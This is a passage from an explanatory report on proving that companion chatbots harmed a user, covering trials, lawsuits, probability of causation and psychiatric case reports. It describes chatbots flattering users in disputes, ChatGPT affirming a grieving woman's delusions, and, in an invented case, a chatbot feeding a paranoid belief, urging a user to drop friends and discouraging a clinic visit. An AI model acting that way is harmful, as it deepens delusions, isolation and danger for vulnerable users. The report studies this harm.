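Because Zhao and colleagues assigned the break from AI at random, they could compare its effect on heavy and light users. People who reported heavier daily use did not gain more from the break. People who had held a ChatGPT account for longer did gain more, which would fit an effect that builds up over months or years, but people who signed up early may differ from later users in many other ways. To find out whether heavy use harms people, researchers would have to assign the amount of use, for instance by capping some users at fifteen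 minutes a day and setting no limit for others.

### Whether influence lasts or accumulates

Much of the evidence on lasting influence comes from experiments in which an AI tries to change people's political opinions in one short conversation. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), UK adults talked with GPT-4o for nine minutes on average, and 36% to 42% of the effect remained a month later. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports on 2,782 people who rated their attitudes again after five to ten months, when the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9. In a related experiment on charity donations with Claude Opus 4.6, the researchers detected no effect on a new donation decision four and a half months later.

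Some effects hold up better over two weeks. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) describes a conversation designed to make people more open to being wrong. Among 400 participants, its effect was as large after 14 days as on the first day. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports a larger shift in moral judgments after two weeks than immediately after the interactions. However, it tested only about 50 people, scores in the control condition had also risen, and the later difference was barely significant once two outliers were removed.

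Fading is less reassuring for companion chatbots because people usually come back the next day, before the effect has had time to fade. Suppose each conversation shifts an opinion by 10 points and 40% of the shift is left after a month. If the effects of daily conversations simply added up, the total would eventually pass 300 points, which is impossible on a 100-point scale. Later conversations must therefore add less than the first, but single-conversation studies can't show how much less. *Talk2AI* (2026), a collection of more than 30,000 turns from repeated persuasive conversations, addresses this gap by measuring people's views after every session.

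In the longer trials, some forms of influence levelled off quickly, some grew, and others, such as the chatbot's novelty, wore off. In Ibrahim and colleagues' study, the shift towards asking the chatbot for advice appeared early and persisted, while the feeling that the chatbot understood them kept growing. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people who discussed emotional topics relied on the chatbot more than people who discussed politics, by 7 points in the first week and 10 points in the fourth.

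Kirk and colleagues also compared a month of conversations with a single one, using a separate group of 1,506 people. Relationship-seeking chatbots raised belief that AI is really conscious by about 5 points after a month but had no detectable effect after one conversation. The effect may have accumulated, but the comparison can't establish that, because the researchers didn't assign people at random between the two studies. They also questioned the single-conversation group a month after its only chat, when any effect could have faded, while the other group had been talking to the chatbot throughout. A better test would randomly assign people to one conversation or twenty and question everyone the same number of days after their last.

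Even a lasting change of opinion may not change what people do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that the approaches that changed attitudes most weren't the ones that got people to act, for example by signing a petition. But in a study by Luettgau and colleagues, cited in *Tailored to you* (2026), people reported following a chatbot's advice on health, careers and relationships after a 20-minute conversation. An expert with evidence that a chatbot strengthened a user's belief therefore needs separate evidence that the belief led to the act.

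#### What one conversation can establish

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a real quarrel with a chatbot for eight rounds. On a seven-point scale, those whose chatbot took their side rated themselves about 1 point more in the right than those whose chatbot disapproved. They were also about half a point less willing to apologise or make amends, and more willing to use the chatbot again.

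Because the researchers assigned the replies at random, the study is strong evidence that a single conversation can change how people judge a dispute and what they intend to do next. This supports the idea that a final reply can matter by itself. The disputes were ordinary quarrels, so the study doesn't show how large the effect would be on someone in a crisis.

The experiments can't show whether the change lasts or would grow with repetition, because each participant had one interaction and answered questions straight afterwards. "Dependence" in the title refers to trust in the chatbot and a stated intention to return, which is very different from the dependence that families describe in lawsuits. Most outcomes were intentions, not behaviour. The closest thing to behaviour was an exploratory analysis of letters to the other person in the dispute, in which 75% of people who received disapproving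 replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who received sycophantic ones.

Cheng and colleagues also left out a neutral chatbot because, they say, people often took neutral replies as agreement. The difference between their groups could therefore mean that flattery made people more stubborn, that criticism made them more humble, or both. Ibrahim and colleagues compared sycophantic and neutral chatbots in a one-conversation study of 1,099 people, and the sycophantic one didn't make people blame the other person more or consider that person's view less. Those outcomes aren't identical to the ones Cheng and colleagues measured, but the result suggests that some of the original effect may have come from the criticism. A court would again have to choose what to compare the flattering reply with, since a family might propose a challenging reply and the company a bland one.

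### Who and what the trials leave out

The longest of these trials lasted six weeks, and participants used chatbots far less than the people in the lawsuits did. Kirk and colleagues asked for at most twenty ten-minute sessions, a little over three hours in total. Participants in Fang and colleagues' trial averaged about two and a half hours. Stein-Erik Soelberg, by contrast, spent hundreds of hours with ChatGPT. Ibrahim and colleagues capped conversations at 20 turns, so nobody could exceed 240 turns in three weeks, while the harmed users whose logs Moore and colleagues studied averaged about 20,000 messages.

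These trials also recruited from the general population or among students, and none set out to study minors or people in a suicidal or psychotic crisis. There are good ethical reasons not to assign a suicidal teenager to a chatbot that might make things worse, but as a result the trials largely didn't study people like those in the lawsuits. Ibrahim and colleagues found that sycophancy affected people with weaker social networks no more than others, but this may not hold for someone who has stopped seeing anyone. Kirk and colleagues lost 11% of their participants and Zhao and colleagues lost 20%, and participants who got worse may have been more likely to drop out.

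#### Averages near zero and serious harm to a few

A chatbot can have an average effect of zero and still harm some of its users. Suppose it worsens the mental health of 1% of users by 3 SD, enough to move an average person to near the bottom of the population, and has no effect on anyone else. The average falls by 0.03 SD, which is within Kirk and colleagues' margin of error of 0.05. If 60% of users also improve by 0.05 SD, the average change is exactly zero. The company could then correctly say that its product had no average effect on mental health, even though it had severely harmed 1% of its users.

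Kirk and colleagues looked beyond averages by counting the people who, over the month, became sadder about parting from the chatbot but liked it less. About 23% of participants fit this pattern. Compared with relationship-avoiding chatbots, relationship-seeking ones produced one extra case for every 23 people, and one for every 11 when the conversations were also emotional. The researchers call the pattern a sign of dependency forming. It is based on people's ratings and is not a diagnosis, and nobody knows how many of these people would go on to have serious problems.

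Severe outcomes are usually too rare for a trial of this size to detect. If none of 2,028 participants came to serious harm in a month, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.15%, or 15,000 of ten million users. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in a severe outcome from 1 in 10,000 people to 2 in 10,000, researchers would need about 235,000 people in each group.

A large chatbot company could run such a trial, though a university team is unlikely to. When the company introduces a new safeguard, such as a less sycophantic model or a limit on late-night use, it could give it to a random half of its users first and compare how often each half shows signs of a crisis over the next six months. Nobody would get a chatbot more dangerous than the one already on sale, and the comparison would include the isolated, heavy and long-term users whom the existing trials miss.

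## Moving from group evidence to a finding about one person

After a trial large enough to detect rare harms, a court would still have to decide whether a chatbot harmed a particular person. Suppose the trial showed that psychotic episodes were twice as common among people who used a certain chatbot. Some of the users who fell ill would have done so anyway, and the trial couldn't show which ones.

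### What experts must prove, and how judges screen them

General causation is whether an exposure can cause a kind of harm at all, and specific causation is whether it caused this person's harm. Meilia, Freeman and Zeegers (2020), in *A review of causal inference in forensic medicine*, advise experts to "rule in" the suspected cause before they rule out others. Doctors never find the cause of many psychotic episodes, so eliminating every other known explanation for a user's psychosis proves little unless chatbots can bring on psychosis.

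Judges screen expert evidence on both questions before a jury hears it. Federal courts follow *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), in which the US Supreme Court told trial judges to check that an expert's method is reliable and fits the facts of the case. Judges can consider whether the method is testable, how often it gives wrong answers, and whether other scientists have reviewed and accepted it.

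California courts follow *Sargon Enterprises v. University of Southern California* (2012) when deciding whether to admit expert testimony. A small maker of dental implants claimed that it would have become a world leader if a university had tested its product properly, and its expert's highest estimate of the lost profits was more than $1 billion. The trial judge excluded the expert's testimony as speculation, and the state's Supreme Court agreed. Law360's *Social Media Giants Must Face Expert Testimony On Harm* (2025) likens the *Sargon* standard to *Daubert*.

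Experts often fail this screening because the studies they rely on differ too much from the facts of the case. In the federal litigation over heavy metals in baby food, the plaintiffs' experts relied on studies of lead and arsenic from any source. The judge ruled that they had not reliably extended those results to baby food. An expert who used four-week trials of ten minutes a day to explain the effect of hundreds of hours of chatbot conversation would face a similar objection.

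A plaintiff who loses on general causation may lose the whole case. Bloomberg Tax's *Social Media Judge Eyes Users’ Authority to Testify on Distress* reports that Judge Kuhl asked whether users could still testify about their own distress if she excluded the scientific experts. The lawyers had to address a federal case about the cholesterol drug Lipitor, in which the court excluded such experts, did not let plaintiffs testify that the drug had caused their diabetes, and later ruled against them without a trial. A surviving chatbot user's testimony should carry more weight than a Lipitor plaintiff's, because people may notice that they feel worse after certain conversations but can't feel what caused their diabetes.

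Judges screen defence experts too. In March 2026 a federal judge excluded key defence opinions in the social media litigation, according to Daily Journal's *Defense experts barred in federal social media addiction trial* (2026).

### From relative risk to a probability

Relative risk (RR) is the risk of harm among exposed people divided by the risk among similar unexposed people. If a study has shown that the exposure really raises the risk, a simple formula turns the result into a probability for one person:

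probability of causation = (RR − 1) / RR

The formula compares the extra cases with all the cases in the exposed group.

| Relative risk | Cases without exposure | Cases with exposure | Extra cases | Probability of causation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 100 | 150 | 50 | 33% |
| 2 | 100 | 200 | 100 | 50% |
| 4 | 100 | 400 | 300 | 75% |

A civil plaintiff has to show that the defendant more likely than not caused the harm, so some courts have required a relative risk above 2, which is known as the "doubling of risk" argument. When *Daubert* returned to a federal appeals court in 1995, the judges applied California law and held that the plaintiffs' statistics had to show that a morning-sickness drug more than doubled the risk of birth defects.

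Other courts treat a relative risk of 2 as a guide. Federal judges can consult the National Academies' *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (fourth edition, 2025). Green, Freedman and Gordis (2011) point out in the third edition's *Reference Guide on Epidemiology* that epidemiologists would not use such a threshold. Lawyers and judges devised it to fit scientific results to a legal standard of proof.

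There is no agreed relative risk for suicide, psychosis or violence after long-term use of companion chatbots. The trials so far have mostly measured average changes in mood, loneliness and attachment over a few weeks. An expert who applies the formula to a chatbot user therefore has to guess the relative risk.

#### Why one person's probability may differ

A relative risk is an average over people who may differ greatly. Green and colleagues quote an example in which an overall relative risk of 1.5 combines a fivefold risk for 10% of people with a 1.1-fold risk for everyone else. The formula gives 33% for the whole group, but 80% for someone in the vulnerable tenth and only 9% for anyone else. If chatbots affect people this unevenly, it matters more whether a particular user was in the vulnerable group than whether the average is above 2.

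Ruling out another cause can also raise the probability that the exposure caused the plaintiff's disease. Green and colleagues imagine a disease with a relative risk of 1.5 in which genes account for half of the cases that would have occurred without the exposure. Of 150 cases in the exposed group, 50 are due to genes, 50 to other background causes, and 50 to the exposure. If a test shows that the plaintiff doesn't have the genes, the 50 genetic cases no longer count, and the probability rises from 33% (50 of 150) to 50% (50 of 100).

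This works only if the causes act independently. Smoking multiplies the risk of lung cancer by about 10 and asbestos by about 5, but together they multiply it by 50 or more. Neither figure alone gives the right probability for someone exposed to both. Chatbot use and lost sleep might combine similarly, as the history and the final reply did in the four-cell example.

#### Harm that would have come later

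The epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins object that the formula can understate the chance that an exposure contributed. It counts extra cases, but an exposure can also bring forward a case that would have happened anyway.

*Years of Life Lost due to exposure* gives an example with two exposed people and their unexposed twins. One exposed person dies during the study, and their twin dies later but before the study ends. Both members of the other pair survive. Each group has one death, so the relative risk is 1 and the formula gives 0%, although the exposure brought forward the only death in the exposed group.

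*Causal inference based on counterfactuals* states that courts count an exposure as a cause if, without it, the harm would have happened later. This could matter to a family who, like Adam Raine's, might argue that a chatbot brought a death forward.

The formula also underestimates the chance of causation when an exposure protects some people. In the earlier example of ten million users, the formula gives one in six, but if the chatbot had caused 500 harms and prevented 300, the true chance was five in twelve. Meilia and colleagues explain that some researchers therefore treat the formula's result as a minimum. This is reasonable for a well-run randomised trial, but in a survey the result can be far too high because lonely or ill people may use chatbots more.

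### What case reports can prove

The clinical evidence gives no relative risk and consists mainly of case reports and reviews of patients' notes. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a 26-year-old medical professional, "Ms. A", who had never been psychotic. After 36 hours without sleep, she began using GPT-4o and asked whether her dead brother, a software engineer, had left behind an AI version of himself. ChatGPT told her that it could never replace him and that a full download of his consciousness was impossible. But during another sleepless night it wrote about "digital resurrection tools" and told her, "You're not crazy." Several hours later she entered a psychiatric hospital. She recovered with medication and went home after seven days.

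Ms. A also had a history of depression, took a prescription stimulant and described herself as prone to magical thinking. After she left hospital, her psychiatrist stopped the antipsychotic and restarted the stimulant. Three months later, after losing sleep while travelling, she again believed she was in contact with her brother. This time the delusions arose largely without ChatGPT's encouragement. Her account had moved to GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate".

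Doctors sometimes test a suspected cause by removing it and bringing it back. In *Westberry v. Gislaved Gummi* (1999), an appeals court allowed an expert to testify, without an epidemiological study, that workplace talc caused a man's sinus disease, partly because his symptoms eased when he was away from work and came back when he returned. Ms. A's case is harder to interpret because her sleep, stimulant, antipsychotic and chatbot all changed. The relapse suggests that she could become psychotic without much encouragement from a chatbot, although the belief that returned may have come from the first episode.

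Pierre and colleagues conclude from the chat log that ChatGPT helped form the first delusion. Amandeep Jutla, a neuropsychiatrist who was not involved, told Live Science that the chatbot was unlikely to be the sole cause. Both views may be right. But the first episode developed over a few sleepless nights, so it is weak evidence about influence over months.

#### Reviews of patients' notes

In the study behind Aarhus University's *New research*, Olsen and colleagues searched the notes of about 54,000 Danish psychiatric patients for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and common misspellings. These words appeared in the notes of 126 patients. For 38 of them, the notes were compatible with harm from a chatbot, including 11 patients with delusions and 6 with suicidal thoughts or self-harm. According to the notes, 32 patients appeared to use chatbots constructively, for example for company or talk therapy.

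The 38 cases can't be used to calculate a rate of harm, because staff had not routinely asked patients about chatbots. The researchers also acknowledge that they don't know what would have happened without the chatbot. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, one of the researchers, nevertheless told the university that there is enough evidence to call chatbots risky for people with severe mental illness. These positions are compatible, because a doctor can sensibly advise caution on evidence that would be too weak for a verdict.

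Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, found 28 patients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center whose chatbot use appeared to have worsened their psychosis. They judged that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 patients and triggered new symptoms in 3 previously healthy people. Seventeen of the 28 were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 3 of 17 psychotic patients who used chatbots for harmless tasks such as finding recipes.

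Bergson and colleagues suggest that people are especially vulnerable early in the illness. Another possible explanation is that psychiatrists ask more about recent influences when a patient first becomes psychotic than after treating the patient for ten years. The researchers say their design can't establish causation.

Case reports can show that a sequence of events occurred and suggest how a chatbot might do harm. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of patients' chatbot use, concludes that the current evidence can't establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis. An evaluator with a complete log, outside records and a preserved copy of the model could reach a firmer view about one person than case reports allow. The evaluator would still need a sound reason to think that chatbots can cause this kind of harm.

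### How clinicians reason about one person

Meilia and colleagues describe a three-step method for individual cases. The expert asks whether the suspected cause could plausibly produce the harm, whether the timing fits, and whether another explanation is more probable. Treating doctors don't usually go through these steps, because the cause of an illness often makes no difference to its treatment. A psychiatrist's notes may therefore contain a careful diagnosis but nothing about the cause of the illness.

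Experts can sometimes estimate the risk from each possible cause of a person's harm. *Medicolegal Causation Investigation of Bacterial Endocarditis Associated with an Oral Surgery Practice* compares one woman's risk of a heart infection from her dental surgery with her risk from age and possible valve disease. At that practice, 14 of 3,756 patients (0.37%) had caught the infection. Nobody has a comparable figure for a chatbot, so an evaluator has to use judgement to weigh its influence against other causes.

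After a suicide, investigators may carry out a psychological autopsy. They interview relatives, friends and doctors, collect records, and reconstruct the person's state of mind in the weeks before death. Researchers in Los Angeles developed the method in the late 1950s to help the coroner decide whether unclear deaths were suicides. The method is less suited to deciding why someone died by suicide, because the witnesses know the outcome and may already blame the chatbot.

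#### Other causes to investigate

An earlier illness makes it more likely that a person would have come to harm even without the chatbot, but it may also make them more vulnerable to the chatbot's influence, so it doesn't rule that influence out. If a user's depression came back every winter for six years and always lifted by spring, and then one year it didn't lift, the evaluator can ask what was different that year.

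Assessing one person's case requires a dated record of every medication start, stop and change of dose. Stopping a drug may be the real cause of a relapse, but if the user stopped because the chatbot advised it, the missed doses are part of the chatbot's effect. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* describes a similar overlap of causes. The clinicians thought the chatbot was one of several factors that affected the patient's engagement with treatment and his decline, but did not consider it the main cause of his illness.

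The evaluator should also establish when any bereavement, breakup or job loss happened, and whether the user became isolated before starting to use the chatbot. The evaluator should check the forums, videos and other chatbots the user consulted, since the user may have picked up a belief there and then asked the chatbot to confirm it.

The order of events helps show whether a chatbot contributed to someone's harm, but it isn't enough alone. Aquilina (2026), in *Digital Echo Chambers*, reports on a 13-year-old girl who arrived at hospital with delusions after seven days of insomnia and confusion. Her chat log held thousands of messages over three months, including replies that suggested she had supernatural powers. The conversations began before her symptoms, so they could have contributed. But she also had cold symptoms and a slight fever, and doctors investigated her physical health extensively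 because some infections and immune disorders can cause sudden psychosis.

### Tests for the history and the final reply

Once the evaluator has a timeline, the following signs help to separate the possibilities. More than one can be true of the same person.

| What the records show | Points towards | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Sleep, work or friendships got worse after heavy use began and well before the crisis | History | An illness may explain both |
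| The chatbot introduced a belief that the user later acted on | History | The user may have met the idea elsewhere |
| The user cut off a friend soon after the chatbot advised it | History | The user may have already decided to |
| The user had given up a plan and returned to it after the reply | Final reply | Something else may have happened that hour |
| The reply contained information or encouragement the user had not had before | Final reply | The user may not have read it or needed it |
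| The user had a firm plan before using the chatbot and never wavered | Neither | The user may have hidden doubts |
| The user repeatedly postponed a plan or sought help after the chatbot's replies | Protection | The user might have done so anyway |

*It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* argues that risk rarely appears at a single tipping point, and lists lost sleep, withdrawal from people and attention narrowing around the chatbot as signs that may come earlier. An evaluator should therefore not dismiss the months of earlier conversation just because no single message stands out. But a pattern across many users can have exceptions, and this user may have been close to accepting help on the last night.

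How the user responded to advice on ordinary matters is also evidence of the chatbot's influence. If the chatbot suggested going to bed earlier, calling the dentist and cooking proper meals, and the user ignored 30 of 32 such suggestions, the chatbot probably had limited influence over the user's actions. If the user nearly always complied, a dangerous suggestion deserves more weight as a possible cause of the harm. However, a user who ignores advice about the dentist may still follow advice about whom to trust.

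A chatbot's protective effect is easiest to detect when the user loses access to it. Suppose a user with repeated crises contacted a relative on most nights when the chatbot urged them to, and got worse during a two-week ban from the app. That would suggest the chatbot was helping, although distress at losing it could also be a sign of dependence. A chatbot that delays one crisis might still deepen the isolation that leads to another months later.

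#### How much one sign should change the conclusion

Meilia and colleagues describe the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of a piece of evidence if one explanation is true divided by its probability if another is true. The two explanations must be mutually exclusive. "The final reply mattered" and "the history mattered" can both be true, so the evaluator should compare "the final reply mattered" with "the final reply did not matter".

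Suppose the evaluator initially puts the chance that the final reply mattered at 30%, which is odds of 3 to 7. The user had called off a plan but returned to it minutes after the reply. If such a reversal occurs in 40% of cases where the reply mattered and 5% of cases where it didn't, the likelihood ratio is 8. Multiplying the initial odds by 8 gives 24 to 7, a probability of about 77%.

Nobody knows the real percentages for chatbot cases, so this calculation can't produce a precise answer. But it shows why a sign that would be common either way, such as a sad message on the last evening, should hardly change the conclusion. The evaluator should also avoid counting related signs separately, because lost sleep, missed work and unanswered texts may all result from the same episode of depression.

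### Dividing responsibility among several causes

A court that finds several causes doesn't have to divide the harm among them. A death is an indivisible injury, because no separate part of it can be attributed to the final reply or to the earlier conversations. A company responsible for both can therefore owe damages for the whole harm.

Some harm can be divided by cause. If a user already had insomnia and later broke an arm during a psychotic episode, a company responsible only for the episode owes damages for the arm and for any worsening of the insomnia. Green and colleagues note that damages are also lower when the chatbot only made a harm happen sooner than when the harm would never have happened without it.

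When several people or companies are at fault, jurors may divide the fault among them. Suppose a California jury awards a family $1 million for financial losses and $2 million for other losses, such as the loss of companionship. It assigns 60% of the fault to the chatbot company, 30% to the user who died and 10% to another app's maker. The user's share reduces the financial award to $700,000. The family can collect all of that from the chatbot company, which can then seek the other app maker's part. For the other losses, the company owes only its 60%, or $1.2 million, so it may have to pay $1.9 million in all.

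These percentages, like the 70% and 30% in *K.G.M.*, measure fault, not the probability of causation. Courts in toxic-substance cases have generally not reduced damages to match that probability, so a plaintiff who shows a 60% probability of causation can recover in full, while one who shows 40% gets nothing. Assigning fault to someone who died by suicide is especially contentious, and some American courts refuse to do it when the defendant had a duty to prevent the suicide. If the person was a child, jurors generally judge their conduct against that of other children of the same age.

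#### When the model changed during the relationship

If one company ran every version of the model, an update may determine which claim succeeds, even though it doesn't divide the damages the company owes. A plaintiff who alleges a design defect has to identify the version that had it. What the company knew and which laws applied may also have changed between versions.

Suppose version A encouraged a delusion for five months before version B replaced it and wrote a careful final reply. The family could still base its claim on version A. If version B's final reply was harmful instead, it might have relied on memories that version A had stored, which a replay test could check.

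Responsibility is harder to divide when a user switched between companies' chatbots, or when one company supplied the model and another wrote the persona and the memory software. The court then needs evidence about what each company contributed.

### A model finding

Dana, an invented user aged 29, had been depressed at 22 but never psychotic. She lost her job in January and began talking to a companion chatbot in February. On 3 April she wrote that a neighbour kept looking at her, and the chatbot suggested that her former employer had hired him. This idea doesn't appear in her earlier messages or searches. In May the chatbot told her that two friends were "not safe", and she stopped answering them within a week. In June her sleep fell from seven hours a night to four.

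At nine in the evening on 30 August, Dana texted her sister that she would go to a clinic with her the next morning. She also told the chatbot, which replied that her sister was working for the employer. Dana opened the message and left home forty minutes later. Two days later, walkers found her with a broken ankle, and she spent three weeks in hospital with psychosis.

The company had preserved the model. In 200 replays with the full history, 62 replies (31%) discouraged her from going with her sister. With neutral histories of the same length, 8 of 200 (4%) did. An evaluator might write:

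> If the same history had been followed by a final reply that supported the clinic visit, Dana would probably have stayed at home that night and avoided the broken ankle. Confidence in this is about 80%, because her text to her sister shows that she intended to go to the clinic, and she left home soon after reading the reply. The comparison for the history is the same hours on the same app, with a chatbot that neither blamed her employer nor turned her against her friends. The replays suggest an 87% chance that the final reply depended on the history. Combined with the 80%, that gives about a 70% chance that the history contributed to the ankle injury through the final reply alone. The history probably also contributed by isolating her. The evidence does not show whether Dana would have become psychotic without these conversations. Losing her job and sleeping badly may have been enough, and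 the chatbot may have made her sleep worse. Confidence that the chatbot caused the psychosis is about 50%, which is too low for a finding that it probably did. A threatening phone call during the forty minutes would weaken the finding on the final reply, and messages from before April in which Dana already suspected her employer would weaken the finding on the history. A positive test for stimulants on admission would make the chatbot a less likely cause of the psychosis. Evidence that her sleep and thinking had improved whenever she stopped using the app, and worsened whenever she returned, would make it a more likely one. The percentages are judgements informed by the evidence, and another careful evaluator could reasonably differ by 10 or 15 points.
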